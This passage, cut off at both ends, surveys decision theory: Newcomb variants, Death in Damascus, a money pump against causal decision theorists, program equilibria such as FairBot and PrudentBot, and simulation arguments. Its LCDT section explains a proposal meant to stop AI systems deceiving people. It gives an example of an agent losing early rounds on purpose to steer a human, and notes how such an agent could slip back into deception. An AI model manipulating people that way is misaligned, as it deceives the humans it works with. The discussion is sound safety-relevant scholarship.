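Suppose someone does play twice, on Monday and on Tuesday, and the predictor expects people to repeat themselves. She fills Tuesday's box B if and only if the agent took one box on Monday. Monday's choice now causes Tuesday's prediction. The agent knows she will take both boxes on Tuesday, when there is nothing left to influence. If p is the probability that Monday's box is full, her expected total is:

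- one box on Monday: $1,000,000 × p + $1,001,000
- both boxes on Monday: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 + $1,000

Causal decision theory recommends taking one box on Monday, by a margin of $999,000. It would still recommend one box if that choice didn't guarantee a full box on Tuesday. The choice only needs to raise the chance of a full box by more than 0.001, because the expected gain on Tuesday then exceeds the $1,000 the agent gives up.

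If an agent learns about Newcomb's problem before the predictor examines her and can bind herself to take one box, causal decision theory recommends that she do so, and pay if necessary.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a theory whose agents, unlike causal decision theorists, do ignore their influence on predictors. The L stands for "lonely", and the proposal is meant to stop AI systems from deceiving people. An LCDT agent starts with the same causal graph as a causal decision theorist. It then traces every path from its decision to any other agent's decision, or to a later decision of its own, and cuts the last arrow on each path. It replaces what it has cut with a fixed estimate of what the other agent will do, based on the LCDT agent's prior belief about its own behaviour. It therefore chooses as if its decision could not affect what any other agent decides.

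An LCDT agent cuts any arrow from its own choice to a predictor's decision. This makes no difference in the ordinary Newcomb problem, which has no such arrow. In the two-day version, the agent would cut the arrow from Monday's choice and take both boxes on both days, at a cost of $999,000.

In the LCDT proposal's example, an agent plays a game of several rounds and scores by choosing the same action as a human. If the agent gets every early round wrong, the human in the last round will copy its choice, which guarantees a match. The last round is worth enough that a causal decision theorist loses the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent tries to match the human in every round because it assumes its choices won't affect what the last human does.

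This protection has serious drawbacks. An LCDT agent can't sensibly ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking won't affect what the person does. It also needs a graph in which someone has marked the agents. If it modelled a person as a collection of mechanical parts, none of which counted as an agent, it would have no links to cut and could go back to deceiving people.

### Death in Damascus

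In Newcomb's problem, the agent's beliefs about her own choice change the options' expected utilities but not their ranking. Gibbard and Harper used an old story to show that such beliefs can also change the ranking. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay where he is or ride to Aleppo overnight. Death has already predicted where he will be and will wait for him there.

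Let surviving be worth 1 and dying 0, and let d be the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus.

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 | 1 − d |
| Ride to Aleppo | 1 | 0 | d |

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. If the man has made up his mind to ride, he should think Death is probably in Aleppo, so d is 0.01. Staying is then worth 0.99 and riding 0.01. If this persuades him to stay, d rises to 0.99 and riding looks better. Whatever he decides, his decision gives him a reason to change it. (Evidential decision theory values both options at 0.01 and doesn't care which he takes.)

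An option is *ratifiable* if it would still have the highest expected utility once the agent was sure of taking it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option unless he can toss a coin that Death can't foresee. Tossing it would give him an even chance of surviving, and knowing that he would toss it would give him no reason to prefer either city.

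Skyrms and others developed versions of causal decision theory for agents who think in stages. The agent begins with some inclination towards each option and uses these inclinations to estimate what the predictor has done. She calculates each option's causal expected utility, shifts her inclinations somewhat towards the options that look better, revises her estimate of the prediction, and calculates again. She stops when another round would change nothing.

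If the man starts out 80% inclined to ride, d is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.206. Staying is then worth 0.794 and riding 0.206, so he becomes less inclined to ride. He stops adjusting when he is equally inclined to do either and both are worth 0.5. If the ride itself lowers the value of riding by 0.1, the two options are equally good when 1 − d = d − 0.1. In that case d is 0.55, and he ends up about 55% inclined to stay. An evidential decision theorist would stay, since she expects to die in either city and staying avoids the ride.

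Deliberation can also overturn a verdict that looked clear at the start. In the textbook's example, a demon offers a choice of three boxes after predicting which one the agent will take:

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, red is the best option, worth about £103. But as she leans towards red, she becomes more confident that the demon predicted it, and green starts to look better. If she treats the demon as infallible, her deliberation can settle at an inclination of two thirds towards red and one third towards green, where each is worth £110.

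It is less clear what such an agent should then do. The man in Damascus has to spend the night somewhere, and if Death can foresee how his indecision will end, he will nearly always die, although his calculation gives him an even chance. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both argue that rational deliberation sometimes ends in a set of probabilities over the options instead of a single option. They agree that the agent may regret whichever option she takes, but Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the option's rationality and Joyce doesn't. Critics including Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reply that deliberation ought to end in a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the question as open. Either way, an agent who deliberates like this pays close attention to the predictor, since she consults her estimate of the prediction at every step.

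### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

The man in Damascus would be in trouble whatever theory he followed. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) adds a safe option to a similar problem and shows that a causal decision theorist doesn't take it.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she can't foresee. Whichever box he buys contains $3 with probability 0.25, so buying loses him $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average, and an evidential decision theorist would buy neither box.

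A causal decision theorist values the boxes using the probabilities he had before considering his own choice. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. It therefore seems to him that at least one box is worth $1.50 or more and that buying it would bring a profit of at least $0.50. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he chose is worth $0.75.

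Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows he will buy one on Tuesday. On Monday he treats Tuesday's choice like any other fact about the world, so he expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

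The seller needs little accuracy to exploit a causal decision theorist, which weakens the reply that he would be too unpredictable. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects a profit of at least $0.05, while she expects to make $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.055. People are at least that predictable in similar games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for rock, paper, scissors that had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code the seller has read, she can predict him perfectly.

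A buyer who chose between the boxes by tossing a coin the seller couldn't predict would make $0.50 on average. But orthodox causal decision theory never requires him to toss it, and permits tossing only when the two boxes seem equally good. One extra cent in box 1 could break that tie. The seller can also watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. He would then lose his dollar by tossing, so under the theory he shouldn't toss, and he goes back to choosing predictably. In this case he loses money because he responds correctly to how the seller would react.

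Requiring his choice to be ratifiable, meaning that he would still prefer it if he were sure of making it, doesn't help him either. If he were sure of buying box 1, he would prefer box 2, and vice versa. If he were sure of buying neither, he would think both were probably full and would prefer to buy one.

The Monday payment is easier to defend than the purchase. Schwarz discusses a related case of Ahmed's, "Newcomb Insurance", in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Since she trusts the predictor, she will bet that the forecast was right. Causal decision theory then allows her to take one box, which gets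 her $125 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and −$75 otherwise. But if she took both boxes and bet that the forecast was wrong, she would get $175 or −$25, which is $50 more in either case.

Schwarz answers that the agent can't choose the better plan. At the first stage she controls only her first choice, and she has to treat her later choice as she would another person's. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone. The same defence applies to the buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday because he can't trust himself on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the conflict between Monday and Tuesday hard to excuse, because nothing happens between the two days that changes what he can influence. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent loses control over box B at a definite moment, when the predictor examines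 her. Schwarz's point about control seems right, but it doesn't help defend the sale itself, which involves only one decision.

Two changes to the theory would help. Under the first, the buyer follows whatever plan he would have committed to before the problem began. This saves him the $0.20, but he still buys a box if Tuesday's sale is the only decision. Strangely, the right choice in Newcomb's problem could also then depend on whether the agent had made a trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor examined her.

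The more promising change is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each box. He could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 has only a 25% chance of being full and another on which box 2 does, and judge each option by its worst expected value. For buying either box, that is −$0.25, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every set of probabilities. But he would no longer be maximising expected utility in the usual sense.

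Oesterheld and Conitzer call the sale a devastating counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory. A defender can reply that buying one of the boxes is always better than declining, because box 2 holds $3 if the seller predicted box 1, and box 1 holds $3 if she predicted box 2. But the buyer can't tell which box holds the money, and he knows beforehand that he will probably pick the wrong one. Since he could keep his dollar instead, this reply isn't enough to defend a theory on which he should buy.

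### Why one-boxers leave richer

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Critics ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Yudkowsky and Soares count the difference in winnings against the theory.

The standard reply is that the one-boxers had better options, and a defector can say the same about richer cooperators. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares one-boxers to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy but didn't get rich by flying business class. A two-boxer who finds an empty box had a choice between $1,000 and nothing, and she chose the $1,000.

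Winnings can't be the only test of a theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that one can invent a problem that rewards people just for following a particular theory, so that every other theory does worse in it. But Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. The comparison with air travel is also imperfect, because the two-boxer's poor options, like the defecting twin's, result from her own reasoning. The reply shows that the two-boxer chose well given her options, but not that her theory is a good one to have.

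Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, separates the two issues by asking which theory a policy-maker should impose on a population, perhaps through education, if she wants people to do as well as possible on average. His causal graph has a node for the theory a person follows, with arrows to both the person's choice and the prediction. Other characteristics, such as age and sex, can also influence both. The arrow from theory to prediction stands for anything about a person's way of thinking that the predictor can detect, perhaps from eye movements or brain activity.

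Let Δ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT, minus the same probability if she imposes EDT. Under CDT everyone takes the extra $1,000, but each person is less likely, by Δ, to find the million. The average payoff under CDT therefore exceeds the average under EDT by

- $1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

so CDT does better exactly when Δ is below $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001. If the predictor can tell perfectly which theory people follow, Δ is 1 and imposing CDT costs each person $999,000. If she goes only by age and sex, changing people's theory has no effect on her forecasts. Δ is then 0, and CDT leaves everyone $1,000 better off.

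Δ depends on whether the predictor's forecasts would follow a change in how people reason, not on how accurate they are. Suppose that older people take both boxes more often than younger people, and the predictor goes by age alone. She may do much better than chance, but her forecasts would stay the same if someone changed how everybody reasons.

Sjölander assumes that people who follow a theory correctly estimate whatever it tells them to maximise. He also assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. With these prizes, that means the probability that she forecasts two-boxing must be more than 0.001 higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. To extend the result to other theories, he assumes that theories which recommend the same act to everyone lead to the same forecasts. He sets aside the possibility that a causal decision theorist could be harder to predict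 than someone who takes both boxes for another reason.

A theory that tells people to randomise can earn them more than one that tells them always to take one box or always to take both. Suppose the chance of a two-boxing forecast is the square of the chance that a person takes both boxes. The best theory would then have people take both boxes with a probability of 0.0005, and they would earn 25 cents more on average than if they always took one.

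The assumption about correct estimates favours CDT when the predictor bases its prediction on age. Followers of EDT take one box because, in the population before the policy, one-boxing was correlated with being young. Once the policy has everyone taking one box, that correlation disappears. A follower who knew about the policy, and realised that her choice was no evidence of her age, would have no evidential reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

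Sjölander's result is compatible with causal decision theory as a rule for choosing acts. The policy-maker acts before the predictor does, so her choice of which theory to impose helps cause the prediction. If she is a causal decision theorist, she will count that effect and impose EDT whenever Δ is above 0.001. She can still advise anyone already facing the boxes to take both.

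## Choosing a program that others will read or copy

A programmer who writes her program before anyone reads or copies it is in the same position as Sjölander's policy-maker, who acts before the predictor does. According to causal decision theory, the program should defect against its copy and take both boxes once it is running. But by the same theory, the programmer has a reason to write a program that cooperates with its copy and takes only one box.

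### Deciding before the copy exists

In a causal graph of the programmer's decision, arrows run from her choice of program to the program's later act, to the act of any copy, and to any prediction based on the code. If nobody has predicted or copied the programmer herself, her choice has no common cause with the prediction or the copy. Intervening on her choice then changes the program's act, the copy's act and the prediction together.

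Her causal calculation therefore gives each program the same value that an evidential decision theorist gives the corresponding act. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating program is worth $1,000,000 and a defecting one $1,000. If Newcomb's predictor reads the code and predicts the choice with 99% accuracy, a one-boxing program is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing one $11,000. A causal decision theorist should write the program that cooperates with its copy and takes one box.

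The programmer chooses a program for what it will earn her, not out of generosity towards the copy. Suppose the programs receive player numbers, and she collects only what the original wins. If she knows the original will be player 1, she should write a program that defects as player 1 and cooperates as player 2, which earns her $1,001,000. If a coin toss decides which player the original will be, that program averages only $500,500, and she should write one that always cooperates.

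### Programs that cooperate with identical code

The rounds of LaVictoire's tournament are *program games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), drawing on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

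His main example was a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program had already appeared in papers by Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014).

If both programmers submit CliqueBot, the files match and each programmer gets $1,000,000. If one submits anything else, the files differ and the other's CliqueBot defects, so the programmer who switched gets at most $1,000. She can't get the $1,001,000 for being the only one to defect, because any edit that makes her program defect also makes the files differ. Unlike a choice of action in the ordinary game, her choice of program affects what the other program does, and causal decision theory counts that effect.

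Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one programmer submits a program that always defects, no program will earn the other more than $1,000. A causal decision theorist therefore has to predict what the other programmer will submit, as she does in a stag hunt.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce a wide range of payoffs. Each player has a threat point, the most she can be sure of getting if the others try to hold her payoff down, which is $1,000 in the twin dilemma. Any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, with or without randomising, are program equilibrium payoffs as long as no player gets less than her threat point. To get these payoffs, the players all submit the same program, which assigns a strategy to each player number and punishes anyone whose code differs.

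Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose the shared program always cooperates as player 1 but cooperates only 0.2% of the time as player 2. Player 1 then averages $2,000 and player 2 averages $1,000,998. Player 1's programmer has no reason to submit a different program, because she would then get at most $1,000.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares text. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that a tiny irrelevant change, such as an added comment, is enough to make it defect against what is otherwise a copy. LaVictoire and colleagues note that Howard wrote his version in BASIC while McAfee used the notation of mathematical logic, so their two programs would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would have to think of each one in advance.

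LaVictoire's "cliquish" decision theory, from *Decision Theories*, adds a rule of this kind to his causal program. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with an opponent whose code is identical, and he extends the rule to code that is different but equivalent. Otherwise it does what the causal program does. He considers this an improvement but also an ad hoc exception, since it gives no guidance about, for instance, three-player games.

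A looser rule would be to cooperate whenever the program can prove that its output will equal its opponent's. This rule loses money against a program that always cooperates. If there were a proof that the outputs match, the program would cooperate and the outputs would match, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The program therefore cooperates and gets $1,000 less than it would have by defecting.

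### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program looks at what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev devised and LaVictoire and colleagues analysed, searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Suppose two programmers write their own versions of FairBot in different languages. It may seem that each program is waiting for the other, and that mutual defection would be just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem settles the matter:

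1. If there is a proof that the first program cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates.
2. If there is a proof that the second program cooperates, the first finds it and cooperates.
3. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
4. The formal system can establish step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves that both cooperate.
5. Each program finds the proof it needs, and each programmer gets $1,000,000.

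The causal program also tries to prove what its opponent does, but it defects when it proves that the opponent cooperates, so Step 1 would fail for it. FairBot gives up the chance of an extra $1,000 in that situation, and its opponent can verify this by reading FairBot's code.

A programmer can't gain by submitting a program that defects against FairBot. If FairBot's prover is sound, it never cooperates with such a program, so her program earns at most $1,000. FairBot does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could get $1,001,000 by defecting.

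LaVictoire and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system to check the second condition. To prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, it must prove that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. FairBot would find such a proof if its formal system were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that FairBot's system is consistent.

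LaVictoire and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators, which may sound mean, with the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so she is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which cooperates unconditionally. Nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by spreading it.

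FairBot as described may search forever. Critch analysed a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length and showed that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the proof from Löb's theorem can be than the proof of its premise. Without a good bound, a programmer knows from Critch's result that cooperation is possible, but not how high to set the limit or how much computing time to allow.

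In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to check results about programs with limited searches. They also determined what happens in their formal system when FairBot meets its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and exploits the other program, which cooperates.

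### Cooperation by simulation

A simpler program would run its opponent's code and copy the result. But if two such programs meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever returns an answer. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's code to find how the opponent would play against it, and makes the same move.

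Let ε be 0.1 and suppose two of these programs meet. The first draws a random number and, with 90% probability, simulates the second. Suppose it does, and the simulated second program also gets the 90% outcome and simulates the first. If this inner copy of the first program draws the 10% outcome, it cooperates. The simulated second program copies that move, and the real first program does the same. The chain takes ten draws on average and ends in cooperation whatever its length. The real second program goes through a similar chain and also cooperates.

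If one programmer submits an unconditional defector instead, the simulating program cooperates 10% of the time by chance and otherwise copies the defection it simulates. The defector averages 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, far less than the $1,000,000 from cooperating. Unlike FairBot, the simulating program sometimes cooperates with a defector, so a small ε is safer but makes the simulations longer. The equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one player defects. A defector then averages 1 + 3ε, so the equilibrium holds only if ε is at most two thirds.

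Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The nested simulations act as the earlier rounds. With more players, the simulations can multiply faster than they end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that a program which simulates each of two others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1.

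Programmers don't need to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the simulating program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, so the simulating program cooperates too, whether or not it copies FairBot's move. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulating program, as long as it tolerates an opponent that cooperates with a defector a fraction ε of the time. CliqueBot, however, cooperates with none of these programs.

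### When the other program can't see everything

All of these equilibria work only if the opponent can detect a change of program. Duclaux and colleagues study games in which each program receives only partial information about the other. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she prefers. If both players have undetectable deviations, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the corresponding Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect. A causal decision theorist should expect this, because a change that the opponent can't detect has no effect on what the opponent does.

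Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of programs in which the more successful ones spread. With eight kinds of program and full access to code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved question about proof lengths, which affects two of the match-ups. Under the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation. More information about the opponent led to more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges at low transparency. These figures depend on which eight programs the researchers chose. The researchers worked out the results of the match-ups mathematically because the proof searches would take too long to run.

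Analysing an opponent's code has worked less well in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that this approach was so fragile in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a later tournament instead gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

### A program that can rewrite itself

If a program that follows causal decision theory can rewrite its own code while running, it can evaluate a rewrite by its effects, like any other action. Suppose a predictor will scan the program at noon, fill box B if the scan indicates one-boxing, and offer the boxes at 15:00. She is right 99% of the time about whatever code she scans. Let p be the program's estimate, after the scan, of the probability that box B is full.

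| | Chance to rewrite at 11:00 | Chance to rewrite at 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Become a one-boxer | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × p |
| Remain a two-boxer | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |

At 11:00, the program should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the rewrite, because the rewrite changes what the scan will find. At 13:00 the scan is over and the rewrite would only make the program forgo $1,000, so it should refuse the rewrite even if it is free.

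But the program wouldn't rewrite itself to always take one box. Suppose another predictor scanned it at 10:00 and filled a second pair of boxes. Rewriting itself at 11:00 can't affect that earlier prediction, so by the causal calculation, the best new version takes one box from the noon predictor and both boxes from the 10:00 predictor. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, dxu, notes that this holds even if the earlier predictor foresaw the rewrite and everything that followed from it. People who discuss these problems online call the new version "Son-of-CDT".

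The same division applies to copies. The new version cooperates with copies made from the new code. A copy made at 10:00 runs the old code and receives the same inputs, so it will rewrite itself at 11:00 in exactly the same way. But neither program's rewrite affects the other's, so each writes a new version that defects against the other, even though the two new versions are identical. The exception is if they will be able to read each other's new code before they act. They are then in a program game, and each has a causal reason to write something like PrudentBot.

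Critics find this cut-off arbitrary. The agent responds differently to the same predictor, with the same accuracy and prizes, depending on whether she scanned the program at 10:59 or 11:01. If the old code already guaranteed the rewrite, she could learn just as much from the earlier scan. Vladimir Nesov, in another comment on Carlsmith's essay, describes the causal agent as gradually ceasing to care about whatever falls outside its future. If the agent rewrites itself, it stops losing these concerns but doesn't recover the ones it has already lost.

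A causal decision theorist can reply that the cut-off isn't arbitrary, because it marks where the agent's influence begins. On this view, the time of the rewrite matters only because it determines which scans the rewrite can affect. Similarly, a person who insures her house at 11:00 is covered for a fire at noon but not for one at 10:00.

She can also deny that wanting to become a one-boxer shows that one-boxing is rational. Carlsmith, who rejects causal decision theory, concedes that an agent offered millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio might do well to make itself believe it, even though Paris would still be in France. But that prize is for holding a particular false belief, and the noon predictor's is not.

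The reply about influence answers the charge of arbitrariness, but causal decision theory still, oddly, recommends installing a program whose later choice it would count as a mistake. At 15:00, the rewritten program passes up $1,000 that it could take without affecting box B. A defender can say that the two decisions have different effects, and that the first was worth making even though it leads to a bad second one. That is consistent, but it means that a causal decision theorist who expects others to read her code has a reason to stop being one, and to do so early. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, Dweomite, imagines two causal decision theorists who see this and immediately commit themselves for the whole class of such problems, without ever doubting their theory.

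## When the agent may itself be the copy or the simulation

A causal decision theorist who hasn't rewritten herself before the predictor's scan may still have a causal reason to take only one box. Suppose the predictor forecasts her choice by running a simulated copy of her in front of imitation boxes and watching what it does. The copy thinks exactly as she does and believes the boxes are real, so she can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty.

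### One-boxing on causal grounds

Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, made this suggestion on his blog in 2005, and Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, discussed it the following year. A mathematics student who had come across neither worked the argument out again in the online post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*. The order of events is roughly this:

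1. The predictor scans the agent and starts the simulation.
2. The simulated agent chooses between the imitation boxes.
3. The predictor ends the simulation, and fills box B if the simulated agent took only that box.
4. The original agent chooses between the real boxes.

The agent doesn't know whether she is making the simulated choice or the original one. Only the simulated choice influences what is in box B. Neither choice influences the other, and neither affects the past.

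We assume for now that she wants the original to end up with as much money as possible, even if she is the simulation. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses the usual $1,000 if she is the original. If she thinks both equally likely, one-boxing has the higher expected value by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*).

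As in the standard causal calculation, the comparison doesn't depend on what she expects her counterpart to do:

| What she expects her counterpart to do | Value of taking only box B | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $500,500 |
| Either, with equal probability | $750,250 | $250,750 |
| Take both boxes | $500,500 | $1,000 |

With these prizes, one-boxing is better if her credence that she is the simulation is above 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

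A reader of the post objected that a theory which lets a choice affect an earlier prediction is no longer causal decision theory. Neal replied in the comments that the agent and her simulation are two people who make two decisions. People are often unsure of their place in the world. Someone might know from family lore that she is descended from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or great-grandchild. I think Neal is right, because the agent still intervenes on a single action and is unsure only about where in the causal graph that action is.

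The argument can support choices that evidential decision theory would otherwise reject. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. After heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. An agent who is sure she is the original knows when she is asked that the coin landed tails, so causal and evidential decision theory both tell her to refuse. But suppose the predictor simulates the request, only after heads, to find out what the agent would have done. An agent who hears the request is then equally likely to be the original after tails or the simulation after heads. The expected gain from paying rather than refusing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950.

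### A predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues describe a less accurate predictor who simulates the agent only if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she ignores the agent and fills box B with probability one half. If it lands tails, she fills the box if and only if the simulated agent takes box B alone. A one-boxer then finds a full box with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

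Before any of this begins, a plan to take one box has an expected value of 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and a plan to take both has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected utility judged at that point, counting everything that depends on the policy. Here, that policy is to take one box.

Once the agent is looking at the boxes, she could be in any of three situations, and philosophers disagree about how she should divide her credence among them.

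| Situation | Credence under halfing | Credence under thirding | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is the original | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, and she is the original | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, and she is the simulation | 1/4 | 1/3 | $1,000,000 |

The disagreement comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. *Halfers* say that on waking, her credence in heads should be one half, because she already knew that she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing. *Thirders* say it should be one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

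For a halfer, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250. For a thirder, the difference is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

Neal is a thirder. He thinks Beauty should update only on the fact that *someone* with exactly her memories exists. If the coin lands tails, she wakes twice, and because the two wakings differ in small details, those exact memories have two chances to occur. This makes tails about twice as likely as heads. The reasoning doesn't obviously carry over to the boxes, because a simulation that matched the original in every detail wouldn't provide a second chance. In that case, Neal's rule would seem to give the halfer's answer.

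Halfers and thirders both take one box in this example, but they can disagree when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Let s be the probability that she runs the simulation. One-boxing is then ahead by the following amounts:

- judged ex ante: $1,000,000 × s − $1,000
- for a causal halfer: $500,500 × s − $1,000
- for a causal thirder: ($1,000,000 × s − $1,000) / (1 + s)

If s is 0.0015, the predictor is right 50.075% of the time. One-boxing is better by $500 ex ante and by about $499 for the thirder, but the halfer thinks two-boxing is better by about $249. The thirder's figure is always the ex ante figure divided by 1 + s, the average number of times that someone makes this choice, so the thirder always agrees with the ex ante ranking.

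### Deciding without remembering

The thirder's success here is an instance of a result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997 about *imperfect recall*. An agent has imperfect recall if she may face the same decision several times without knowing how often she has faced it. Beauty is an example, and an agent who is perfectly simulated is in the same position, since the simulation's choice is like an earlier choice of her own that she can't remember.

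In such a game, a policy gives each action a probability, and the agent uses the same policy at every choice she can't tell apart. Under *generalised thirding*, her credence in each situation is proportional to the number of times she should expect to be in it. She then evaluates an action causally, by supposing that she takes it this once and follows her policy everywhere else. Causal decision theory permits a policy if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to do anything else. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable.

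To see why, suppose the agent changes her policy very slightly, so that at each choice there is a tiny probability ε that she takes action a instead of doing what she would have done. The chance that this happens twice is of the order of ε², which is small enough to ignore. The change in the policy's ex ante value is therefore

- ε × Σ (expected number of times she is in the situation) × (gain from taking a there and changing nothing else)

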